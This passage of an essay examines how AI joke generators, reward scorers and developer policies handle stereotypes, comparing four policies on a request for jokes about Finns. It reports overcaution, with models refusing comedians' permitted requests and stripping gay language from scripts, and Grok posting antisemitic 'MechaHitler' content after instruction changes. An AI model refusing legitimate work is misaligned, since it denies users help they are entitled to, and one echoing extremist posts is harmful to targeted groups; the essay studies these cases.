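| Stereotyped a profession | 0.678 |
| Mentioned no such group | 0.669 |
| Stereotyped a race | 0.612 |

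Jokes with racial stereotypes scored lowest, and jokes with religious stereotypes scored no higher than jokes that mentioned a group neutrally. Some of the apparent reward for stereotypes may therefore be a reward for jokes about people's sex or religion. These figures come from one model, so the ranking could differ for other models.

Dogra and colleagues also checked whether stereotypical punchlines were unexpected, as incongruity theory would lead one to think a funny punchline should be. They used surprisal, which is high when the model considers its own words improbable:

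surprisal = −(1/n) × [ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(pₙ)]

Here n is the number of words or word pieces in the punchline, and each p is the model's probability for one of them, given the preceding text. In the OLMo 2 models, surprisal fell from 2.83 for punchlines without a stereotype to 2.76 for strongly stereotypical ones, so the typical probability of each word rose from about 5.9% to 6.3%. In the other three models, surprisal rose from 2.65 to 2.75. The researchers interpret the drop in OLMo 2 as a sign that stereotypes are built into what it learned about humor. But the differences are small, and the researchers acknowledge that stereotypes may be just as predictable in text that isn't meant to be funny.

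### Comedian personas and a request not to offend

Users often ask for jokes in the style of a particular comedian. To test the effect of such requests, Dogra and colleagues told the models to speak exactly like one of 50 famous comedians, from Richard Pryor and Don Rickles to Dick Van Dyke and Mary Tyler Moore. The table gives the average share of jokes that received each label.

| Label | Who assigned it | Plain request | As a comedian |
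|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | Classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotypical | Language model | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Toxic | Classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic | Language model | 34.6% | 39.3% |

Three of the four shares rose by four to five percentage points, but the language model detected almost no increase in stereotypes, and a decrease for the middle-sized OLMo 2 model. The averages cover all 50 comedians, so they don't show whether most personas had a small effect or a few had a large one. If a model imitates Don Rickles, who was famous for insulting his audience, an increase in insults may just mean the imitation is good.

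The toxicity rates differ far more between the two measures than between the personas. The classifier labeled about 71% of the ordinary completions toxic and the language model labeled about 35% toxic, so their labels differed on at least 36% of the jokes. Whether most of these jokes count as toxic therefore depends on the measure. The classifier was built to detect hate speech, and it may react more to a joke's subject than to how the joke treats it, as the HaHackathon systems did.

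In another test, the researchers told two of the models to complete each joke "without being offensive." The instruction reduced stereotypes more than toxicity, according to the language model's ratings. For the middle-sized OLMo 2 model, the stereotypical share fell from 61% to 52% and the toxic share from 48% to 46%. For Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, the stereotypical share fell from 61% to 44% and the toxic share from 27% to 26%.

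Dogra and colleagues conclude that for many setups the models have no likely punchline that is both funny and non-toxic. A simpler possibility is that some setups were already toxic. The researchers removed stereotypical setups but don't describe removing toxic ones, and they scored the setup and punchline together, so a joke with a crude setup may be labeled toxic even if its punchline is harmless. Some stereotypes may have remained because a model could reasonably consider a joke about a thrifty Scot, for example, inoffensive. An instruction that named stereotypes might have removed more of them.

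### Headlines that people rated

The scores so far come from software. For a human view, Dogra and colleagues turned to satirical headlines that ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had written from serious ones for an earlier project, in which people judged whether each was funny. A language model then labeled the headlines for stereotypes. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Model | Stereotypical among funny headlines | Stereotypical among unfunny headlines |
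|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 9 of 44 (20%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 39 (21%) | 5 of 55 (9%) |
| Mistral | 8 of 34 (24%) | 10 of 65 (15%) |

All three differences go in the same direction. The abstract reports that stereotypical jokes appeared up to 10% more often among outputs that people found funny, and the largest gap, for GPT-4, is 11 percentage points. But the comparison includes only 46 stereotypical headlines. Overall, 21% of the funny headlines were stereotypical, compared with 13% of the others. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirteen.

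The toxicity labels are of little use here, because the language model also rated about 82% of the original, serious headlines toxic, presumably for mentioning wars and crimes. Among ChatGPT-3.5's headlines, the funny ones were rated toxic slightly less often than the unfunny ones.

Human ratings therefore give weaker support to a link between stereotypes and laughter than the software scores do, so developers who train a model to raise those scores could get jokes that people don't find any funnier. A humor scorer trained on Reddit votes will learn the taste of Reddit users, including any taste for stereotypes, and a model trained on its scores may learn that taste too. Dogra and colleagues call this a bias amplification loop. They showed that the scorers favor jokes with stereotypes, but they did not observe the loop because they did not retrain any model on the scores.

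### Fifty candidates and a prediction of the audience

Newer systems do select jokes in this way. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 37 teams built systems to write jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. To prevent the reuse of old material, the organizers required each joke to include an unusual pair of words or refer to a recent headline. People then compared the jokes two at a time and picked the funnier one.

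*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes the winning entry in English and Chinese. Tikhonov and Ivanov used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to write 50 candidates for each joke, then used another model to predict which candidate an audience would prefer. That model compared jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. The features also include dark humor and the use of "established stereotypes or behaviors" to give a joke recognizable characters.

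A feature on the list doesn't necessarily help a joke win, since the model could also have learned that audiences dislike it. The feature that covers stereotypes is also broad. A pun about the price of air for car tires got full marks for it, though the pun contains no characters. So the entry shows that stereotypes are a factor in how a leading humor system chooses jokes, but not that the system chooses more jokes that use them. Tikhonov and Ivanov recommend an explicit safety filter because humor can easily become offensive.

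Their tests also give a reason to doubt scorers like the one Dogra and colleagues used. A preference model trained on Reddit votes predicted the preferred joke in other Reddit pairs 83% of the time. On two collections of judgments from other people, it was right 51% and 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the researchers asked a language model which of two jokes was better, its choice matched people's only 32% to 41% of the time. Results below 50% are strange and may come from a quirk of the test, but they give little reason to trust a language model that rated two-thirds of all jokes hilarious.

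All this selection added little. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the organizers ran with simple prompts for comparison, tied for first place in every part of the competition. Most of the elaborate systems that scored higher led by less than the margin of error. If that result holds more widely, a developer who stopped selecting for funniness, or who removed stereotypical candidates first, would probably still get jokes that were nearly as funny. One entry, Nebi Soyal's BVAHAHA system (2026), already checked its jokes for hate speech and rewrote those that failed before ranking the rest.

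Stereotypes don't seem necessary for a high humor score either. *HumorRank* (2026) used language models to judge jokes by nine other models and found that the better joke writers relied on incongruity, brevity, escalation and absurdity. Two judges agreed on which model was funnier in 34 of the 36 possible pairs. But judges trained on similar text may favor the same jokes, so their agreement doesn't show that people would rank the models the same way.

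### Making pictures funnier

*Humor as a window into generative AI bias* (2025), by Roger Saumure, Julian De Freitas and Stefano Puntoni, found a different bias in images. The researchers had noticed odd changes when they asked ChatGPT to make pictures funnier, according to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*. In one case, a white man driving a car became an obese man in oversized glasses.

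To test this systematically, two assistants who didn't know the hypothesis gave ChatGPT 150 prompts describing human activities, then asked for a funnier version of each picture. They did this twice, producing 600 images in total. The team recorded the race, sex, age, body weight and visual impairment of the people shown.

Women and racial minorities appeared less often in the funnier pictures, while old people, heavy people and people with poor eyesight appeared more often, usually as caricatures. For example, someone reading a book might become a frail old person with thick glasses. The researchers had expected the funnier pictures to include more racial and gender stereotypes. Saumure attributes the result to companies working harder to prevent bias against groups that attract political attention than against other groups.

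The baseline makes the pattern harder to interpret. Saumure told PsyPost that only about 10% of the original images showed women and none showed heavy people. The share of heavy people could therefore only rise. Cartoonists also traditionally use glasses, wrinkles and large bellies to exaggerate a figure, so the image generator could have learned these features from cartoons even if nobody had tried to correct its treatment of race.

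ChatGPT wrote descriptions of the pictures and passed them to DALL-E, a separate image generator, and most of the shift seems to have come from DALL-E. A developer who checked only the written descriptions would have missed much of the problem. The researchers tested only one system, which had faults common at the time, but the risk applies to any product in which one model writes instructions for another.

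When funny pictures include fewer women and minorities, people who ask for a comic scene get one populated by white men, though the change can look like protection because nobody caricatured those groups. Professional comedians had complained of something similar in text.

### Comedians at the Edinburgh Fringe

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops that Google DeepMind researchers ran for twenty professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten attended a three-hour workshop at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and the other ten took part in three later workshops online. Each received £300. They spent about 45 minutes writing comedy with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires, and then talked in groups for an hour. These models are long obsolete, so the comedians' complaints are mainly of historical interest.

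Most participants enjoyed writing with the models but weren't proud of the results. They gave the models an average score of 54.6 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Six called the output bland or generic. One compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist." Participants found the models useful for structure and first drafts but usually had to write the punchlines themselves.

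Ordinary people were easier to please than comedians. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, found that people who didn't know who wrote the jokes rated ChatGPT-3.5's at least as funny as those written by laypeople. Someone who reads one joke may enjoy it, but a comedian who asks for fifty notices that they are all alike. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite a 2023 test in which more than 90% of 1,008 ChatGPT jokes repeated the same 25.

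The comedians also blamed safety filters. One said the model stopped responding to requests for dark humor, apparently because it flagged the writer as a suicide risk. Others couldn't get sexual or mildly offensive material. Several objected that comedians routinely write things they later cut. As one put it, "if you don't like the bad stuff that it writes, you won't use it." When a filter removes an offensive draft, the writer can't find out what was wrong with it or turn it into something better.

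Some participants thought that the filters restricted minorities most. When one asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, the model answered that it was committed to "a respectful and inclusive environment." Another reported that the model readily wrote a monologue from the point of view of a white man. The two requests may have been worded differently, so they couldn't establish a pattern on their own, but Kim and colleagues later measured such differences rigorously. The anecdote still shows what a refusal is like for a comedian who draws on her own life. She asks for help with a routine about people like herself and is told, in effect, that the subject is a danger to others.

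Models could also erase identities without refusing a request. One participant said the model took the gay language out of a script to make it more acceptable. Another switched the conversation to Indian languages and still got characters called Maria, Evan and Lexi. A third couldn't use the term "white supremacy" and had to find another way to say it, which makes satire about racism harder to write.

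Mirowski and colleagues had predicted these complaints before the workshops and asked about them directly, so the discussions can't show how often the problems would have come up unprompted. The participants were also unusually open to AI, which the researchers think probably made the scores more favorable than comedians in general would have given. Two of the researchers perform comedy with AI, and the company that employed them made one of the models discussed.

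### Comedians who use newer models

A recent survey suggests that many comedians now find AI useful. In *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 performers from a stand-up community that works in Chinese and English. About 71% used language models to refine or review their scripts, and 47% used them for ideas. This fits what the Fringe comedians said, since editing a script is closer to providing structure than to providing jokes.

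Of those who used AI, 31% had encountered a safety refusal. Judging by the percentages, that was 11 of 35 people, nine occasionally and two often. Those who had been refused were more likely to want to use AI more in future. Cui and colleagues infer that refusals don't put comedians off, but heavy users probably also get more refusals because they make more requests.

The survey covers a single community, and it doesn't show what the refused scripts were about or whether minority comedians met more refusals than others. The survey and the low refusal rates that Anthropic reports for harmless requests suggest that outright refusal is a smaller problem for comedians than it was in 2023, though it has not gone away. No one seems to have used current models to repeat the Edinburgh discussions of erased identities.

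### Stereotypes from the model and stereotypes from the user

The two lines of research seem to support opposite policies. Developers should filter stereotypes more strictly if funny jokes tend to be stereotypical, but less strictly if filters remove what minority comedians want to say about themselves.

Research on moderation suggests that better filters alone won't solve this problem. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarizes earlier audits in which automated systems were more likely to wrongly flag speech by or about marginalized groups. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight current systems on three slurs that some members of the targeted groups now use with pride. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better than general language models at recognizing this use. The researchers also doubt that adding a definition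 to a model's instructions can fix the mistakes, because telling pride from contempt requires judging the context. A comedian's joke about her own family presents the same difficulty, although slurs are harsher than most jokes.

Developers can avoid part of the conflict by treating a stereotype that the model adds differently from one that the user asked for. Nobody loses anything if an office sketch doesn't mention the accountant's nationality, but a Finnish comedian who requests a routine about Finnish silence is asking for the stereotype itself.

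The way a system discourages stereotypes matters as well. Dogra and colleagues recommend weighing humor against harm, and the simplest way to do this is to subtract a penalty:

adjusted score = H − λ × S

H is the humor score, S is the stereotypicality score from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much stereotypes count against a joke. In the invented penny example, if S is 1 for the joke about the Scot and 0 for the others, a λ of 0.1 lowers the joke about the Scot from 0.90 to 0.80, and the pun about the liquid asset wins with 0.85. The user loses little, because the pun's humor score was nearly as high.

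Suppose all fifty candidates for the Finnish comedian's routine rely on Finnish silence and have an S of 1. The penalty lowers every score by the same amount, so the funniest joke still ranks first. A filter that blocks everything with a high S would delete all fifty. But the penalty can fail when S varies, as it does in practice. If one candidate is only a remark that every culture communicates differently, its S is low, and a large λ will rank it first. The comedian then gets the kind of bland material that the Fringe participants complained about.

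A developer could therefore use a large λ when the request mentions no group and a small one when the user has made a group the subject. This wouldn't protect anyone from a hostile user, who also names the group, so the developer would have to rely on other signs in the request, such as a stated wish to humiliate a coworker. Nobody seems to have tested a variable penalty on jokes, and it would work only as well as the stereotype classifier behind it.

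One comedian at the workshops wanted performers to set the filters themselves. That would suit a professional who knows the audience and will take responsibility for the joke on stage. Mirowski and colleagues go further and suggest that communities of artists adapt models to their own norms, though they admit that relying on a small community to prevent harm carries risks. A performer can also choose badly, and a setting that gives a Finnish comedian better jokes about Finns would give them to anyone else who used it.

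## Developers' rules, and one request tested against four policies

Comedians who want to set a model's filters themselves can do so only as far as its developer allows, and developers publish some of these limits. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave and illustrates many of the rules with invented requests, including a few for jokes.

### What OpenAI's rules cover

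The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule a rank, which determines who can change it. Nothing in a conversation can change a root rule. Operators, which OpenAI calls developers, and users can switch off a user-level rule by asking explicitly. An implicit request is enough to override a guideline, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has allowed it to swear.

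Two of these rules cover most disparagement humor. A root rule forbids hateful content about protected groups, including "any language that demeans or dehumanizes." Under a user-level rule, the model should avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals unless someone asks for it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a short and balding computer science professor asks for a roast. The model should joke about the professor's height and hair, and declining counts as a violation. An operator could therefore build an app that insults its users' appearance, but could not allow it to demean their religion.

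The joke about shoes breaks neither rule when it is about engineers, because they aren't a protected group. It is unclear whether the version about Finns breaks the root rule. OpenAI's list of protected characteristics names race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability and ends in "etc.", which presumably includes nationality. But the rule doesn't define "demeans," and a reasonable person could decide that calling people shy doesn't demean them. The rule makes an exception for critical, analytical and educational uses but doesn't mention comedy or people who joke about themselves, so a model that applied it strictly would refuse the Finnish comedian's request.

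The examples also cover how to refuse. When a user asks for a list of hilarious racist jokes, the approved answer declines in two short sentences and offers sharp jokes that don't punch down. OpenAI rejects a version that suggests celebrating diversity instead, calling it judgmental and preachy. When a user wants taunts for a gay schoolmate, the model should likewise offer ways to be funny without putting anyone down. Kim and colleagues would have scored these approved answers as refusals, so a high refusal rate in their test doesn't necessarily mean that a model offered no alternative.

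Another root rule requires the model to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations." OpenAI extends this to majorities. The model should refuse to write a roommate ad that excludes White people, although it may write one that excludes parents. The promise not to punch down does not fit this rule well, because that phrase usually means that some groups deserve more protection than others.

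OpenAI's examples about accents come closest to the problem of stereotypes that nobody requested. If a user asks for an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent, the model should speak in a realistic one. OpenAI counts a refusal as a mistake. It also counts comparing the cloud to a tortilla factory as a mistake, because that adds a stereotype when the user asked only for an accent. By the same reasoning, a model asked for an office sketch shouldn't add a stingy foreigner.

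The model may classify or translate offensive text that a user supplies, so it can help a moderator label a hateful joke that it would refuse to write.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and added a default that the model should follow relevant social norms.

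The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec probably keeps the substance of the ban on demeaning protected groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an older edition and found the firmest principles unchanged, the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same, and the whole document similar in philosophy and practice. The examples about racist jokes and accents are less certain to have survived. The first illustrated a guideline on how to refuse and the second belonged to the style rules for voice conversations, so OpenAI may have dropped either one with the rest of the style guidance.

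Some of OpenAI's new rules matter for jokes, though OpenAI wrote them to address other problems. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a principle of contextual integrity, under which something that suits a private reply may be out of place in an email or a document. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. Similarly, a joke that suits a chat with a friend may be out of place in a company newsletter. The model also shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. If a best man once asked for jokes about Finns for a toast, the model shouldn't put one in a message it drafts to his Finnish client.

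Mowshowitz quotes a passage about users who might later regret a request, such as one to draft an angry email. The model can point out what the user may have overlooked, but the decision remains the user's. If an editor wants the joke about shoes in a newsletter, the model could therefore remind her that the two Finnish engineers will read it, then write the joke if she still wants it. The reminder takes her a few seconds, but it doesn't help the engineers if she ignores it.

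Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older examples about jokes have the same weakness. Few people need help deciding whether to write a list of racist jokes, or a roast for a professor who asks for one. The best man's request is harder, and more typical of what users want.

These rules also describe an aim, since OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rulebook (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

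### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. Most people who ask for a few jokes about Finns presumably want a laugh, so Claude should usually write them. If the user adds that a new coworker needs humbling, more of the people who might send that message probably want to demean someone.

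The constitution lists creative expression among the values Claude should weigh, and treats lecturing users or assuming bad intent on thin evidence as failures. Operators can loosen or tighten many defaults, but Claude should ignore an instruction to demean users in ways they wouldn't want. An app that advertises roasts can still insult its users, because they want to be roasted. The document leaves so much to judgment that users and operators can't easily predict from it whether a particular joke will be allowed.

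Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI bans hate speech and harassment but allows exceptions for artistic or educational reasons. Google also lets businesses that build on its Gemini models adjust how strictly separate filters block harassment and hate speech, so a comedy app and a bank can choose different settings. This is close to what some of the comedians in Edinburgh wanted, but the business controls the settings and the performer may not.

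Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids using them to harass or bully individuals or groups. Anyone can download and retrain these models, so the policy is a license condition and can't guarantee how a copy will behave. xAI publishes the standing instructions it gives its Grok chatbot, so outsiders can see some changes to Grok of a kind that other companies make in private.

### Meta's internal standards and Grok's posts

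Published rules can differ from the ones that staff use. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set rules for staff and contractors on what its chatbots could produce. The document banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of their protected characteristics, such as a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than White people. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages that drew most of the criticism, which were about romantic conversations with children.

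The example about race was a serious argument, not a joke. But a rule that lets a chatbot demean a group in earnest when a user asks would presumably also let it do so in a joke. According to Reuters, the document also stated that its standards didn't necessarily describe ideal answers. A company can reasonably permit some jokes that it wouldn't want its chatbot to tell unprompted. Still, outsiders who read only Meta's public policies couldn't have known what the company permitted.

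In July 2025, Grok's account on X, xAI's social network, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and apologized. It said the underlying model was not at fault and blamed a change to the code and instructions that connect the model to X. The change was live for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human. According to xAI, these instructions about tone led Grok to echo extremist posts.

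Each of these instructions would make sense for a comedian's writing assistant, which has to match its user's tone and must be willing to offend. In a public thread, however, whoever had posted set the tone, including people who wanted to provoke the bot. xAI's explanation doesn't show whether a differently trained model would have reacted the same way to these instructions, so training may also be partly at fault. When asked for a joke, a model can use the surrounding conversation to understand the request without adopting the attitudes expressed in it.

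### Four policies

The simplest policy is to refuse every joke that belittles a protected group. It can be applied without information about who is asking or who will hear the joke, and users can't get an exception by inventing a story. Philips's argument supports this policy for jokes that can reasonably be expected to ridicule people for their ethnicity. Khorramrouz and Levy favor something similar for stereotypes. The policy mainly disadvantages people who want to joke about themselves or their friends. It still allows harmless puns about a group, but a cautious model may refuse those too, as happened in the tests of friendly requests.

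A developer could instead apply one standard to every group, which Kim and colleagues recommend for requests. The model refuses cruel jokes and writes friendly ones, whether they are about the rich or the poor. Anyone can check this by swapping the groups and comparing the answers, and no user has to wonder why the model will joke about his group but not another. OpenAI's rule on consistent standards also supports this approach. But equal treatment doesn't determine how strict the standard should be, and if jokes about some groups do more harm than jokes about others, a single standard will be too lenient for the more harmful jokes or too strict for the less harmful ones.

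That is the argument for protecting groups according to their social position. Budak makes it in general terms, out of concern mainly for people who are already vulnerable, and smith applies it to jokes by criticizing comedians who punch down. The policy calls for the most caution where a mistake would probably hurt most, but it also requires ranking groups. Benatar's objection to fixed rankings applies especially to a model that uses the same weights in Zimbabwe and Sweden.

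Under the last policy, the model judges each joke by its context, and asks a question or offers a changed joke when the context is unclear. This is closest to what Benatar and Anderson recommend for human speakers and to the approach in Claude's constitution. When the model has good information, this policy should lead to the fewest mistakes. But it is the hardest to audit, because two similar requests can properly get different answers, and a model's bias can look like sensitivity to context.

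OpenAI's 2025 rules would also limit the questions a model can ask. In its section on illicit requests, OpenAI tells the model never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. It does want the model to ask questions that help it tailor an answer. With jokes, the same question can serve either purpose. A model might ask "Who will be at the party?" to fit the joke to the audience, or to decide whether to write one at all. The first use is easier to defend, because an honest user who answers always gets a joke.

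### One request in five settings

Suppose a user asks for five jokes about Finns and adds a sentence saying what they are for. The table gives the likely output under each policy and the main error. These entries are deductions from the policies, not results from testing models.

| Setting | Refuse belittling jokes | One standard for every group | Protect by social position | Judge by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
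| Finnish comedian's set | Refuses or offers puns; he loses a routine about himself | Writes friendly jokes; they may be too tame for the stage | Writes jokes, some of them sharp; it may give anyone the same ones | Writes sharp jokes in his voice; it is fooled if he lied |
| Wedding toast | Writes a toast without the stereotype; the guests miss a harmless joke | Writes stock jokes about Finns; they say little about the groom | Writes stock jokes about Finns; it may overlook what his family finds rude | Writes about the groom or asks about him; the question may be unnecessary |
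| Work newsletter | Refuses or offers puns; it may block a joke the engineers wanted | Writes the joke about shoes; two new employees have to live with it | Writes the joke about shoes; it overlooks the employer's power | Jokes about the move or the office; this is overcautious if the engineers chose the topic |
| Children's quiz | Writes puns; it may refuse even these | Writes friendly jokes about silence; some children meet the stereotype here | Jokes about Finns but avoids other nations; the quiz leaves those countries out | Writes puns and odd facts; they may be dull |
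| Anonymous public bot | Refuses or offers a pun; most users meant no harm | Writes a mild joke; a few users aim it at someone | Writes a mild joke but refuses for other nations; the difference looks arbitrary | Falls back on a default; it has almost no context to judge |

A mistake matters most with the comedian's request, because the stereotype is his material. A developer could apply the same standard to every group but vary it by product. It could treat Finns and Yemenis alike while letting a comedy app allow sharper jokes than an airline does. The comedian would then get his routine from the comedy app, and a comparison between groups within either app would still show equal treatment.

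Protection by social position looks permissive in his row because Finns are a fairly secure nationality in most places. A model that considers only the target will refuse a Yemeni comedian in the United States who asks for the same help, so the rule denies help to a member of the group it was meant to protect. The developer can avoid this by making an exception for insiders, as most of the models Kim and colleagues tested seemed to do, but it then has to rely on what users say about themselves.

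Three of the policies would permit an acceptable joke for the wedding, and they differ mostly in how good the joke would be. Five stock jokes about Finns would suit any Finnish groom. A model that knows or asks a little about this one might write that he was in love for two winters before he mentioned it. That joke still relies on the stereotype of Finnish reserve, but the guests will be laughing at a man they know. If the user gives no details and the reception starts in an hour, the model should write something mild at once and offer to adapt it.

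In the newsletter case, a blanket refusal does better than the two policies that look only at the groups. Finns as a nation don't need protection from a joke about shyness, but two new employees may need it when the joke comes from their employer. No ranking of nationalities accounts for that. A model that judges by context could suggest a joke about the office coffee instead, or propose that the editor show the line to the engineers first. The model would be wrong if the engineers had written the item themselves and only wanted help with the wording, so a short offer is better than a refusal here too.

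A children's quiz has little need for stereotypes. A child who has never heard that Finns are quiet can still get a joke about a race in Helsinki that ends at the Finnish line. The pun mentions the nationality without belittling anyone, so even the strictest policy permits it. There is little evidence that jokes teach stereotypes, but the experiments on this used adults, and the question is less urgent when puns are such an easy alternative. If the policy based on social position leads to a twenty-country quiz with jokes about Finland and Canada but solemn facts about Yemen, the children may notice which countries the jokes leave out.

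Judging by context helps least when a chatbot doesn't know who is asking. Grok had a whole thread to read, and reading it made things worse. An airline's chatbot has only one sentence from a stranger. It could ask what the joke is for, but most people won't answer an airline's questions to get one joke, and those with bad motives won't answer honestly. The model therefore needs a default from one of the other policies. Because the airline's customers came to change a flight, a pun or a joke about airports is a sensible choice, and the homesick Finn loses little. A general chatbot has more reason to write the joke about shoes, because people go there for help with toasts and comedy routines.

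### Users who say they belong to the group

In the comedian's case, a model that judges by context depends on his claim to be Finnish, which it can't check. How much such a claim is worth depends on how many people make it falsely:

share of claims that are true = m / (m + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of requests that come from members of the group, and f is the share of nonmembers who falsely claim to be members. The formula assumes that every member mentions being one. If 30% of the people who ask for sharp jokes about Finns are Finnish and 10% of the others lie, about 81% of the claims are true. If half of the others lie, only 46% are true. A developer that lets the claim decide how a request is handled gives people a reason to lie, so claims that were reliable before the rule may be unreliable after it.

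OpenAI's 2025 rules contain one example of this reasoning, in the section on political persuasion. A father of two describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give general arguments rather than ones tailored to his profile, since otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Yet the model should take the balding professor at his word. The rules give no reason for the difference, but the likely harm from a false claim can explain it, since a lie from the professor would probably lead only to a joke about a hairline.

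The same comparison works for jokes about groups. A user's claim to belong to the group hardly matters for mild jokes, because the model can write them for anyone. The claim shouldn't be enough to get vicious jokes, because Finns can be as cruel about Finns as anyone else, and a liar could do more harm with the result. Membership matters most for jokes in between, which sound affectionate from an insider and hostile from a stranger. For these, a model can accept the claim and still limit what a liar would gain. If the comedian mentions his grandmother's sauna and his father's three-word phone calls, the model can build the routine on those details. A stranger who invented them gets jokes about an imaginary family, which are harder to use against real Finns than a numbered list of jokes about Finns.

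Verifying users' identities would be worse than the problem. A company would have to collect proof of nationality, religion or sexual orientation before its model could tell certain jokes, and many members of the groups most in need of protection would have good reasons not to provide it. Guessing from a name or earlier chats requires no proof, but it still means judging people by their profiles. Under the new Model Spec, the model should distinguish between what a user has said and what it has inferred, according to Cornelißen. By that rule, a past request for Finnish recipes doesn't count as a statement that the user is Finnish.

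### Jokes that reach another audience

Even an honest request can produce a joke that reaches people it wasn't meant for. If a guest films the toast and posts the clip, people who have never met the groom will see a man making fun of Finns. The video doesn't show the friendship that made the joke acceptable. The same can happen to a comedian's set or a page from a quiz. An AI system can't control how a joke is shared once it has answered.

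A developer would do better to have the model consider how likely a joke is to spread and who would then see it than to require it to write every joke for the least friendly audience that might ever see it. The newsletter reaches hundreds of people by design, and a bot on a social network publishes everything it writes. Under the stricter rule, the best man would get the same pun as the airline's customers, and the comedian would get nothing he could use. The rule would spoil many jokes to prevent a few bad clips, since most toasts are never shared outside the room.

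The way a joke is written also affects how easily it can be reused. Five jokes about Finns can be posted in any group chat, but the line about two winters only works with the groom. Tying jokes to the groom therefore limits both what a user can gain by lying and what someone can do by reposting them, and it usually makes the toast better. It isn't a complete solution, because a user can remove the groom's name, and a comedian needs lines that work for an audience of strangers.

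When the user has named the audience, the model can also mention the risk. It might tell the best man that a joke about Finnish drinking will sound different to people who see only the video, and leave the choice to him. A warning like this makes sense when the user has mentioned a livestream or a company page. If the model added one to every joke, the warnings would come across as lectures and users would soon stop reading them.

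Moderation models judge jokes rather than write them. If a Finn posts the joke about shoes and a stranger reposts it under a photograph of a Finnish coworker, the words are the same, but the repost targets the coworker. A platform that applies one decision to every copy will either punish the Finn or leave the coworker exposed, so it has to judge each post separately, with its picture, caption and replies. This takes more computing than matching text against a list of known jokes, and at a platform's scale the judgments will still often be wrong.
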